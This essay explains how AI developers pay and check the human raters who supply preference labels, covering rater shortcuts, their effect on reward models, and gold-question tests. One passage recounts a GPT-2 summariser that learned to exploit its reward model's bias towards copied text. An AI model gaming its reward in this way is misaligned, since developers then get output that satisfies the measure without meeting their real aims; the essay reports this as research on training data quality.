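# Incentives for Careful Work by the Human Raters Who Train AI

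## What raters do and why their care is hard to see

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of their abilities from huge quantities of text. Developers then pay raters to judge, compare, score or correct the models' outputs, and sometimes to write better ones. They refine the models by training them on what the raters submit. A rater who spends ten minutes on a judgment can submit the same answer as one who spends ten seconds, and the developer usually cannot tell which of them worked carefully. Research on how to pay for careful judgment under these conditions draws on contract theory, a branch of economics, and on older studies of online piecework.

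### The work

A rater's basic task is to read a prompt and two responses and choose the better response, a choice recorded as a preference label. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on training models with human feedback, describes the usual rating screens, some of which offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while others offer eight points and no tie, which forces a choice. Developers commonly reduce either scale to "A" or "B" before training. The chosen response only has to be better than the other, so a rater may have to choose between two wrong answers. Developers favour comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

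Many projects ask raters to do more than compare responses. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to describe the work of raters on ChatGPT, for which OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors. They read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wanted, and then rate and critique a set of responses. Their instructions ask for accuracy and a natural, suitably warm style, though two conscientious people could easily disagree about the style. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review.

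Raters also write and apply rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer must contain. A computer can test whether a program runs but has no comparable test for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, so developers pay professionals to spell out the criteria. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI, describes Katya, a former freelance journalist who joined a project in which several hundred people invented prompts, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) reprints a recruiting email from the staffing company Mercor that offers a similar mix of writing prompts and reference answers and grading model output.

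Some raters have the separate job of reviewing other raters' work. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in a memoir that Longreads excerpted, recalls queueing on a round-the-clock video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. Reviewers can skim the work they check as easily as other raters can skim a prompt.

### Who employs raters

AI laboratories buy much of this labour through intermediaries. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the brokers that recruit professionals and place them on projects for companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Lambert, describing the purchase from the buyer's side, says that the laboratory and the vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. A contract of around $500,000 counts as small.

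The trade has grown fast. In November 2025 Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. By August 2026 it was paying more than $4 million a day to 30,000 people, an average of a little over $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from developers of AI models, according to figures from The Information relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Roughly two-thirds of revenue goes to the contractors. In November 2026 the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and its chief executive, Foody (2026), put its network at more than five million experts in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. Since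 Mercor pays 30,000 people a day, most of that network must not be working for it at any given moment.

Raters' pay varies widely. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, reports a median wage of $15 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. For work in law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* showed a median advertised rate of $300 an hour at one platform and $24 at another on December 4, 2026. Some raters earn by the hour and others by the task, which affects how much they stand to gain from carelessness.

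### From preference labels to a trained model

A single label is of little use to a developer, but many thousands of them can train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response raters would prefer. The reward model assigns every response a score. In the standard formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a rater prefers one response to the other. If response A has score *a* and response B has score *b*, then

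chance that a rater prefers A = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)).

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and scores of 2 and 1 give 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the labels as closely as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the labelled pairs.

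In both procedures, the raters' choices decide what counts as a better answer. The standard formula assumes that every label is a real preference drawn from the range of preferences in the population, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out. The formula gives a label that a rater picked at random the same weight as one chosen after ten minutes of reading.

### What diligence is

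Diligence is the effort a rater puts into reaching a judgment. Liu and colleagues model it as a number between 0 and 1, the share of comparisons that a rater treats carefully. In their model, the rater flips a coin on the rest. Real raters who take shortcuts, producing a label without making the judgment, seldom choose so randomly, but the number is convenient because it separates effort from everything else that affects a label.

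Much besides effort affects the quality of a rater's work. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018), a survey of research on online piecework, defines a task's quality as the extent to which the output meets the expectations of whoever ordered it. It traces quality to the workers' abilities, the clarity of the instructions, the incentives and the checking process, among other causes. Bad output is therefore weak evidence of low effort, since it may come from unclear instructions or from a rater who tries but lacks the skill to judge correctly.

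Suppose a user asks whether a lease allows a tenant to leave early. Response A answers yes, and response B answers no. B is right because of an exception on the fourth page. A diligent rater reads the whole lease and finds the exception, but misunderstands it and chooses A. A larger bonus would not improve this rater's next label, but training or a different assignment might.

Another rater picks B without reading the lease, because B is longer. The label is correct even though the rater was careless. This kind of luck is common when there are only two options, because a coin flip is right half the time. A developer who looks only at the answer will pay this rater as if they had read the lease.

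On matters of taste, a careful rater can disagree with the majority without being mistaken. For example, a rater might read two drafts of a wedding toast twice and prefer the dry one, when most other people prefer the sentimental one. If the aim is to learn what the population prefers, leaving out this rater's vote makes the labels a slightly worse sample. Yet any system that pays raters for agreeing with the majority would mark this rater down.

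Diligence is harder to judge when a rater asks an AI about the lease. A rater who has the AI point to the relevant clauses, reads them and then decides for themselves has made the judgment the developer asked for, perhaps better than they could have alone. A rater who copies the AI's verdict has taken a shortcut, but may submit the same label after the same amount of time. A workable test of diligence is whether the rater would have caught an AI mistake that they were able to spot. A third rater, who reads the clauses only to confirm the AI's conclusion, falls between these two, and the definition allows for this because effort comes in degrees.

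A rater can be diligent but dishonest. One rater might study the lease, see that B is right, and submit A because they believe reviewers like confident answers. Another might think hard with an AI's help on a project that forbids it, and not disclose it.

The data offer little support for dividing raters into good and bad ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares how much each rater's answers vary across questions on the same theme with how much they would vary at random. Most raters were more consistent than chance, and their scores formed a continuous spread, without separate clusters of reliable and unreliable people. This is indirect evidence about diligence, because inconsistency can have causes other than low effort, but it fits with people taking more care over some items than others.

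### The price of care

Economists use the term moral hazard for the problem that arises when one party pays for effort it cannot observe. Here, the developer cannot observe how much care a rater puts into a label. Careful work takes the rater time and concentration, while most of the benefit goes to the developer. The problem can arise without bad intentions. Liu and colleagues assume none, and point to exhaustion and lack of expertise as ordinary causes of poor labels, but they expect raters to drift towards answers that save effort if no one monitors them.

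A laboratory that buys from a vendor has the same problem, because it cannot see how thoroughly the vendor selects and supervises its raters. Lambert reports that data companies repeatedly failed to deliver what their contracts required until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

For example, a rater might receive a batch of 60 comparisons. A careful judgment takes five minutes and a careless one takes one minute, so the batch takes five hours with care and one hour without. If the rater's time is worth $20 an hour, the rater gains four hours, worth $80, by being careless with the batch. These numbers are realistic for routine work. Raters in *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI systems that judge answers about very long videos, took a median of 7 to 11 minutes to choose between two answers and earned an average of $8.23 an hour. Median pay in the American survey was $15 an hour.

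The $80 is easiest to see when the developer pays a fixed sum per batch, because the careless rater earns the same money in a fifth of the time. A rater paid by the hour gains the same four free hours only by working one hour and logging five, which is one reason for employers to track working time. Katya had to agree to monitoring software on her computer before she could start. Such software can show that a rater was at the screen for five minutes, but not that the rater was weighing the two responses.

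Now suppose that the developer offers a performance bonus, extra pay for a batch that passes some test of quality. A rater who thinks only of money will take care if

bonus × (chance of earning it with care − chance of earning it without care) ≥ cost of the care.

The difference in the brackets matters as much as the bonus, because careless raters have little reason to change if they also tend to win the bonus. The table shows this calculation for the $80 batch.

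| Chance of passing with care | Chance of passing without care | Smallest bonus that makes care worthwhile | Average bonus paid to a careful rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15% | $100 | $95 |
| 90% | 50% | $200 | $180 |
| 90% | 80% | $800 | $720 |

The rater values the five hours of careful work at $100. With the sharp test in the top row, the developer can buy them for about $100 by adding $5 of base pay. With the blunt test in the bottom row, they cost $720, and most developers would rather accept careless work or look for a better test.

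The pay has to be good enough for the rater to accept the job, a condition contract theorists call individual rationality. It also has to make care the better choice once the rater has accepted, which they call incentive compatibility. If the developer could observe effort directly, only the first condition would matter, and $100 would be enough. The pay in the table exceeds $100 because the rater cannot earn less than nothing on a failed batch. Liu and colleagues derive a similar gap instead from the rater's dislike of risk, since even a careful rater sometimes fails the test through bad luck and loses the bonus.

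Most raters can choose to be careful on only some of the comparisons. One who skims 15 of the 60 saves an hour, worth $20, and lowers the chance of passing only slightly. The condition must also hold for this kind of partial skimming, but both the saving and the drop in the chance of passing are small, which makes moderate slackness harder to deter than outright guessing. But raters who find the work interesting, or who fear losing it, have other reasons to be careful, which the formula leaves out unless we count them as a lower cost or a larger bonus.

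### Why preference labels are harder to check than image labels

The condition for care depends on a test that careful raters pass more often than careless ones. Such tests were fairly easy to build for older kinds of labelling. If the task is to say whether a photograph contains a bicycle, a supervisor can see the right answer at a glance. The developer can mix in some photographs whose contents it already knows, called gold questions, and count the errors.

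Preference labels often have no right answer, and people who are trying hard disagree about them. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons in which two screened experts judged every item. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, partly because they used a five-point scale, which offers more ways to differ than a choice between A and B. Stricter instructions reduce disagreement but don't eliminate it. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), where raters used a rubric to compare legal answers, agreement between people reached about 80% in a blind check of a small sample. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to clean up preference data, also reports that some preferences remained ill-defined under a structured protocol.

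People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The sample is small, and the labels alone don't show why the other choices changed. The participants may have been careless on one of the days, or the two responses may have been so close that a careful person could choose either.

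Liu and colleagues' coin-flipping rater is much harder to detect when careful people disagree. On a batch of 60 clear photographs, a careful rater might get 59 right and a coin-flipper about 30, so the two are easy to tell apart. On 60 comparisons where 60% of careful people would prefer one response and 40% the other, a careful rater sides with the majority about 36 times and a coin-flipper about 30 times. The coin-flipper will reach 36 or more by chance in roughly one batch out of thirteen. A rater who is careful half the time averages 33 and is very hard to distinguish from a fully careful one over a single batch. Detection is even harder than these numbers suggest, because the developer would need many other raters' labels on the same items to know which response the majority prefers.

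Liu and colleagues explain why a developer cannot judge an individual rater by whether the trained model improves. Developers pool each rater's labels with those of many others, and often with AI-generated labels, then test the finished model on dozens of measures. A batch of 60 labels makes up 0.06% of a pool of 100,000. The results also come late. According to Lambert, a buyer hopes to see the model improving by the fourth or fifth week of a six-week contract, when the vendor has already delivered most of the labels. If the model does not improve, the cause may be careless raters, unclear instructions, or a training team that was not ready to use the data.

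## How raters cut corners, and what it does to the training data

A rater who wants to save four hours on a batch of 60 comparisons still has to submit 60 labels. Raters can produce labels without careful judgment in several ways, which differ in the traces they leave and in how much they damage the reward model. Some raters hand the work to an AI, but the shortcuts below don't require AI.

### Types of shortcut

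The simplest shortcut is to click at random. Random labels have no relation to the responses, so they pull every comparison towards an even split. A single random label can't be told apart from a sincere label on a close call. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, examined the problem on Chatbot Arena, a public website whose visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Nobody pays the visitors or rewards careful votes. Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of 55,000 real votes with random ones and recalculated the rankings of three models. One rose five places, one fell five and one stayed where it was. The researchers could not estimate how many of the real votes were random. They suggest that a platform with many votes from each person might do better to look for careless people than for careless votes, because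 people who disagree about single answers tend to agree about which models are better overall.

Some raters press the same button every time, which leaves long runs of identical labels. If the software shuffles the two responses between left and right, always clicking left produces labels as random as coin flips. On a numerical scale, a rater can give everything a typical score. In an early OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at first asked raters for scores from 1 to 10. They found that when most scores fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, simple strategies could get past the quality filter. They switched to asking raters which of four texts was best.

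Other raters read, but stop early. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text on the screen so that raters had to move the mouse over words to read them. The 300 participants each earned $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons. On average they skipped about 22 words of the response they rejected and 16 words of the one they chose, mostly towards the end. Stopping early can be sensible, since a response that gets the main fact wrong in its first line may not deserve a full reading. Pairs of raters who agreed had read about as much of the text as pairs who disagreed (58% and 57% of the words), and de Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm quality. But agreement is a weak test of quality here, because raters who all skip the last paragraph can agree and still miss the same mistake in it.

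A rater can also take the first acceptable answer and ignore the rest, which would produce extra votes for whichever response the screen shows first. De Langis and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) found that raters preferred the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%. But the same raters had also scored every response on its own, and the responses from the first position scored slightly higher there too, so the gap probably reflects quality rather than a habit of picking the first answer.

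Raters can choose between answers more quickly by going by length, format and a confident tone than by checking the content. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), common errors in preference data include seeing longer answers as more helpful and preferring fluent wrong answers. These habits make the labels correlate with cues such as length, but so does good judgment when better answers are also longer. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters compared outputs that the researchers had built to differ in quality, and the better outputs tended to be longer. Length was associated with about 66% of the raters' above-chance preference for the better output. This estimate assumes that being longer helps the better output as much as being shorter would hurt it, and the paper warns against treating all of it as bias. Pairs in which the better answer is shorter give a cleaner test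 of whether raters are relying on length.

Some labels also take more work than others. For example, a rater might accept a suggested label with one click but have to type out any correction. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) sets out to test whether raters correct less when corrections take more work, and cites earlier evidence that people answering surveys learn to avoid answers that trigger follow-up questions. The same habit in raters would leave the training data with a surplus of whichever label ends the task soonest.

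When a task requires writing, a rater can submit nonsense. A supervisor who reads it can usually recognise it, unlike a careless click. The signs of the other shortcuts can also have innocent explanations.

| Shortcut | Trace | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking at random | Agreement with others close to chance | Close calls or differences in taste |
| Pressing one button | Long runs of identical labels | A batch where most items deserve the same label |
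| Stopping early | Unread text, missed errors near the end | One response is plainly worse from the start |
| Taking the first acceptable answer | Surplus of votes for the first position | Better responses happened to come first |
| Judging by length, format or tone | Labels follow the cue | The cue goes with quality |
| Submitting nonsense | Gibberish or irrelevant text | Misunderstood instructions, poor command of the language |

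### Nonsense on a Google project

The best-known case of raters submitting nonsense concerns Scale AI, a company that supplies human labels to AI developers. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, relays an investigation by Sam Blum of *Inc.*, based on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Between March 2023 and April 2024, Scale AI ran Bulba Experts, a project meant to employ experts in relevant fields to train Google's AI systems. The documents describe large amounts of "spam", which included gibberish, false information and reasoning that contributors had generated with ChatGPT.

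According to the former contractors, many spammers got paid, and some came back after the company removed them by disguising their location. A former manager recalled that clients required degrees but nobody verified them. The manager also recalled 800 spammers joining the team at once, with too few people to track them down. Some memos told staff to turn away or remove contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. A rule like that also excludes every careful rater in those countries, and spammers can get around it by disguising their location.

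Scale AI rejected the story as full of inaccuracies, and a spokesperson said the documents showed safeguards that removed spam before it reached customers. Both accounts can be true, since the documents mostly concern what contributors submitted and the denial concerns what the company delivered. A passage from *Inc.*, quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), leaves open whether the spam damaged Google's data. The episode is good evidence that shortcuts can overwhelm a large vendor's checks, but it is little help in estimating how common they are, because neither side gives the share of submissions that were spam. Some contributors also lacked the required degrees, so the episode reflects lack of skill as well as lack of effort.

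### A shortcut that a model learned

In a classic example, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model that may have picked up its raters' shortcut. The model was a version of GPT-2, an early language model, and they trained it to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters supplied by Scale AI read each text with four possible summaries and picked the best. For each kind of text, the researchers used 60,000 of these choices to train a reward model, which they used to train the language model.

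The resulting model copied most of its sentences whole from the source, 71% of them when summarizing Reddit posts and 98% when summarizing news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by a person 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. They slightly preferred an even cruder method, a program that copied the first three sentences of the text, which beat the model 55 to 45 on Reddit posts and 60 to 40 on news.

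One of the two explanations Ziegler and colleagues offer is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. They found 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. On this view, the raters did what they were asked, and the instructions were at fault.

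Raters preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries more strongly than accuracy alone can explain. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters mainly checked whether a summary's sentences appeared in the source, because this is much faster than judging whether it covers the important points. This is an inference, since they did not watch the raters work. They also admit that they failed to catch the behaviour in time. The project collected labels continuously while the model trained, and by the time the checks identified a poor rater, some of that rater's labels had often already gone into the reward model.

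If the suspicion is right, the raters' habit added errors to the labels and also trained the reward model to consistently favor copied text. The language model then learned to exploit that bias.

### Why shared shortcuts do more harm than random ones

Suppose careful raters prefer the shorter of two answers by 60% to 40%. If a fifth of the raters click at random and the rest are careful, the shorter answer still wins with 58% of the votes (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50). If that fifth always pick the longer answer instead, the shorter one loses with 48% (0.8 × 60).

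Random clicking can only pull the result towards 50%, but the shared shortcut can reverse it. In this example, that takes only a little more than one rater in six. The result is harder to reverse when careful raters agree more strongly. If they prefer the shorter answer by 90% to 10%, more than four raters in nine would have to follow the shortcut.

When careful raters prefer the right answer 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula puts its score about 0.41 above the wrong answer's. If a fifth of raters click at random, the gap shrinks to 0.32, so the reward model still scores the right answer higher, but by less. If a fifth instead always choose the longer answer, and that answer is wrong, the gap becomes −0.08 and the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher.

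More data can make up for a weakened preference, but it can't correct a shortcut that raters share. Establishing the 58% preference as firmly as the 60% one takes roughly 56% more labels, which is expensive but possible. Extra labels from raters who share the shortcut only make the developer more confident that the longer answer is better. Most datasets have just one label per pair, so the reward model does the averaging across many similar pairs, but the arithmetic is much the same.

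A shared shortcut can even make the labels look better. Suppose careful raters prefer the shorter answer 60 to 40 on half of the pairs and the longer answer by the same margin on the other half. Two careful raters will agree 52% of the time. If a fifth of raters click at random, average agreement falls to 51.3%. If a fifth always pick the longer answer, it rises to 53.3%, because the shortcut adds more agreement on pairs where careful raters prefer the longer answer than it removes on the others. A developer who tracked only agreement would conclude that the raters had become more careful.

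Cleaning the data with a model has the same weakness. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on all the human labels in a collection, then reversing every label that did not match the model's prediction. This reversed 25% of the labels in a public collection from Anthropic and 20% in a collection of summary comparisons. The results suggest that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. The method works well against random errors, which the reward model cannot predict. But if the reward model has learned to favour longer answers, the method will reverse the labels of careful raters who chose the shorter answer.

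Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed some of the labels in the same Anthropic collection, which has 160,800 training pairs, to measure how bad labels affect reward models. A random click matches the careful label half the time, so reversing 10% of the labels imitates a workforce in which a fifth of the raters click at random. At that level, a small reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice. The average gap between the scores of the better and worse responses was more sensitive, halving when Wu reversed 16% of the labels for the small model and 33% for a larger one.

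The effect depended heavily on which labels Wu reversed. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the clearest preferences changed the small model's choice on 23% of test pairs, while reversing the 30% with the weakest preferences changed it on 40%. Reversing the weakest preferences did about as much damage as reversing half of all labels at random, which leaves no information in them. Real shortcuts are unlikely to reverse every close pair, but close pairs are where a rater has most reason to rely on a surface cue.

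Wu's results also show that as random errors leave the labels with less information about quality, the reward model relies more on response length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed at random. Developers may not notice the problem from the reward model's own scores. When Wu used a model trained with half of the labels reversed to pick the best of up to 64 responses, its picks were no better than random ones, but the scores it gave them kept rising as the number of responses increased.

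### Telling carelessness from what resembles it

Careful raters can also disagree with one another and answer inconsistently, so these signs don't reliably show carelessness. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science undergraduates with a strong interest in the subject, gave them unlimited time and let them ask questions. The students judged the reasoning, writing style and other aspects of answers to open-ended questions. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a filter that removed raters for low agreement would have removed all four.

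Dsouza and Kovatchev investigated whether some items are ambiguous. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of responses in two formats, scoring each response separately and comparing the two directly. Few items caused strong disagreement in both formats. A student's preference was the same in both formats 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed on a direct comparison (59%). Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one of the formats, and only 12% were reversals. So the format of the question changes the answers, even with the same people and texts. But the study did not measure effort, and careless answers could produce some of the same pattern.

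When a rater scores an identical item more than once, any change in the score must come from the rater. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines 44 cases in which a person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 47 and then 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt, and the first score suggests that the rater had not read the response. The paper classes 25 of the 44 cases as answers from people who had no real preference, and 14 as preferences that people made up on the spot from whatever stood out. But it sorted the cases by content, which cannot distinguish a careless click on a greeting from having no view about greetings.

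The same paper tests the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters in *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people scored how harmful it would be for an AI to comply with various requests. These are harm ratings rather than preference labels. On a scale from 0 to 100, the more inconsistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower on average. The researchers then simulated majority votes among five raters at a time and reported that filtering flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. An appendix lists 17 flips when only the consistent half vote and 11 when only the inconsistent half do. *PluriHarms* has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% appears to combine the two counts, and removing the inconsistent raters would flip about 11%.

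Even 11% is a lot, but the result does not show that the inconsistent raters were careless. The paper reports that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks. Its measure may also penalise careful raters, because it counts raters as inconsistent if their scores vary widely within a theme, such as cruelty to animals. A rater who reads closely might give a mild request on that theme 10 and a vicious one 90. A rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions cruelty would look more consistent, and also stricter. *PluriHarms* interprets much of the variation between raters as real differences of opinion. It found that models tailored to individual raters predicted their scores better than models of the consensus did, which would not happen if the raters were clicking at random.

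In Wu's best-known experiment, which concerns a different kind of unreliability, 50 people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, Wu used the next page to present the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and asked them to explain why they chose it. Participants failed to object to 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then defended the other answer as "specific and accurate" although it was wrong.

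This does not show that the participants chose carelessly. The page displayed only one response, with no label to compare, and some people may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Several participants who had not objected at the time described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Earlier experiments found the same effect when people chose between photographs of faces. The finding matters more for written explanations, which Zhao and colleagues recommend to discourage careless votes. Participants wrote as much, and took as long, to explain swapped choices as real ones, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the rater had reasons when choosing.

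Records of how raters read come closer to separating carelessness from indecision. In de Langis and colleagues' data, raters who disagreed with each other read more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds per word against 315) and more often went back and forth between the two responses. This suggests that they were reading carefully and found the choice difficult. Reading very fast and skipping most of the text suggests carelessness, unless one response was obviously bad. However, the mouse tracking used to record reading slows people down, and raters who know they are being recorded may read more carefully than usual.

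Fatigue also reduces effort, but its effect builds up as the work goes on. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh. For two of the three, runs of five or more became common from the fifth batch, when agreement fell most steeply. Three people are too few to generalise from, but the method is easy to apply because it needs only rater identities and timestamps. Where fatigue is the cause, breaks may help more than bonuses.

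Ratings can also change over time for reasons unrelated to effort. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines Chatbot Arena votes on models that stayed fixed for months and attributes the drift in those votes to rising standards. A developer who compared this year's labels with last year's might mistake similar drift for carelessness.

Distress is the least studied of these possibilities. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that prolonged stress may shift what raters prefer, for instance towards responses that offer immediate emotional reassurance. This could happen even if the raters work as hard as ever. Suppose that calm raters choose the more reassuring of two responses half the time and strained raters choose it 70% of the time. If strained raters supply half of the labels, 60% of all labels favor the reassuring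 response. Because raters on the same project face the same conditions, many of them could share the shift, and averaging their labels would not remove it, just as it does not remove a shared preference for length.

This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no evidence that the shift occurs. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who screen harmful content, not from people who compare chatbot responses. A test would need records of what each rater had seen beforehand, how long they had worked, and when they took breaks. Public collections of preference labels usually lack these records, and some do not identify which rater supplied each label.

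## Checking raters with questions whose answers are known

Disagreement and inconsistency are hard to interpret, partly because the developer seldom knows the right label. Gold questions avoid this problem because the developer already knows their right labels, and they are among the most widely used checks in paid online labelling. They reliably catch raters who click at random, but usually miss raters who are only slightly careless.

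### Setting up the test

The developer first collects items with known answers. Experts can supply the answers, or the developer can reuse old items on which many raters agreed. In preference labelling, a gold question is a prompt with two responses, one clearly better. It should look like every other item in the batch.

The developer then decides how many gold questions, meaning those with known answers, to mix in with the ordinary ones. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, cite a rule of thumb from research on estimation tasks that sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. That gives about 8 gold questions for 60 labels and 32 for 1,000. Other projects have used far more, such as one gold question for every four ordinary ones.

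The developer also needs a pass mark and a consequence for missing it. One project on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower, for example, required raters to score at least 70% on an entry test and on hidden questions throughout the work. The platform removed anyone who fell below that mark, and the project threw out all their labels. Milder consequences include a warning, retraining or the loss of a bonus.

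Gold questions are expensive because someone has to settle each answer. In 2011 Oleson and colleagues proposed a cheaper source, programmatic gold. The developer alters reliably labelled items in a controlled way, so it also knows the right answers to the altered items. Liu, Cai and colleagues explain in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) that people choose the alterations by auditing earlier data by hand. In preference labelling, a developer might copy a correct response and change one date, making the copy the worse of the two. A single good response could yield dozens of gold questions this way.

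### What ten questions can detect

Suppose that a batch contains ten gold questions, each a choice between A and B, and that the pass mark is eight. A careful rater gets 95% of such questions right. A rater who guesses on a tenth of the items still gets 90.5% right, because half of the guesses are lucky. If *p* is the chance of getting one question right, then

chance of passing = *p*¹⁰ + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + 45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)².

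The three terms are the chances of getting exactly ten, nine and eight right. The table also shows what happens with a stricter pass mark.

| Rater | Right on each question | Passes at 8 of 10 | Passes at 9 of 10 | Passes at 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully careful | 95% | 98.8% | 91.4% | 59.9% |
| Guesses on a tenth of items | 90.5% | 93.8% | 75.5% | 36.9% |
| Guesses on half of items | 72.5% | 45.2% | 19.2% | 4.0% |
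| Clicks at random | 50% | 5.5% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

With a pass mark of eight, nearly all random clickers fail the test, as do more than half of the raters who guess on half the items. Few of those who guess on a tenth of the items fail. Requiring a perfect score would fail most of this last group, but it would also fail two in five careful raters.

Slight carelessness is expensive to deter with a bonus because it lowers the rater's chance of passing so little. In the earlier example of a 60-item batch, clicking through everything saves the rater $80 worth of time but cuts the chance of passing by 93 percentage points, so a bonus of about $86 would make care worthwhile. Guessing on six of the items saves only $8, but it cuts the chance of passing by just 5 points, so deterring it takes a bonus of about $160.

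Using more gold questions better separates careful raters from those who guess. With 100 gold questions and a pass mark of 93, a careful rater passes 87% of the time, and one who guesses on a tenth of items passes 26% of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred. A batch of 60 is too small for that many, so the developer would have to add up a rater's results over several batches. This is fairer than removing people after a single failure. If a developer gave ten gold questions in each of ten batches and removed anyone who failed in any one batch, it would lose 11% of its careful raters and 47% of those who guess on a tenth of items.

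Gold questions measure accuracy, which depends on skill as well as diligence. A careful but less skilled rater who gets 85% of the questions right fails the ten-question test 18% of the time, while the more skilled rater who guesses on a tenth of the items fails 6% of the time.

The table also assumes that careless raters guess at random. A rater who always picks the longer response will pass if the longer response is right on eight of the ten questions. The developer can prevent this by choosing questions so that the longer response is right on only half of them. The developer can do the same for other cues, such as bullet points or a confident tone.

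### Gold questions as training

Most gold questions stay hidden, but a developer can also reveal the right answer as soon as the rater has responded, which researchers call visible gold. Hettiachchi and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, tested it on a task in which workers drew boxes around all the faces in a photograph. Each of the 140 photographs contained between 1 and 14 faces, and the workers had already qualified for this kind of task. After each gold photograph, the screen showed the correct boxes next to the worker's own and listed the faces the worker had missed.

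The researchers measured accuracy as the average overlap between the workers' boxes and the correct ones, counting a missed face as zero. Accuracy was 73.7% in the ordinary version of the task and 75.5% when one gold photograph accompanied every four ordinary ones. They tried four other remedies, two of which changed the pay, but none did better than the ordinary version. Showing all the gold photographs at the start produced the same average as spreading them out, but accuracy then declined as people kept working, whereas it held steady when the gold photographs continued.

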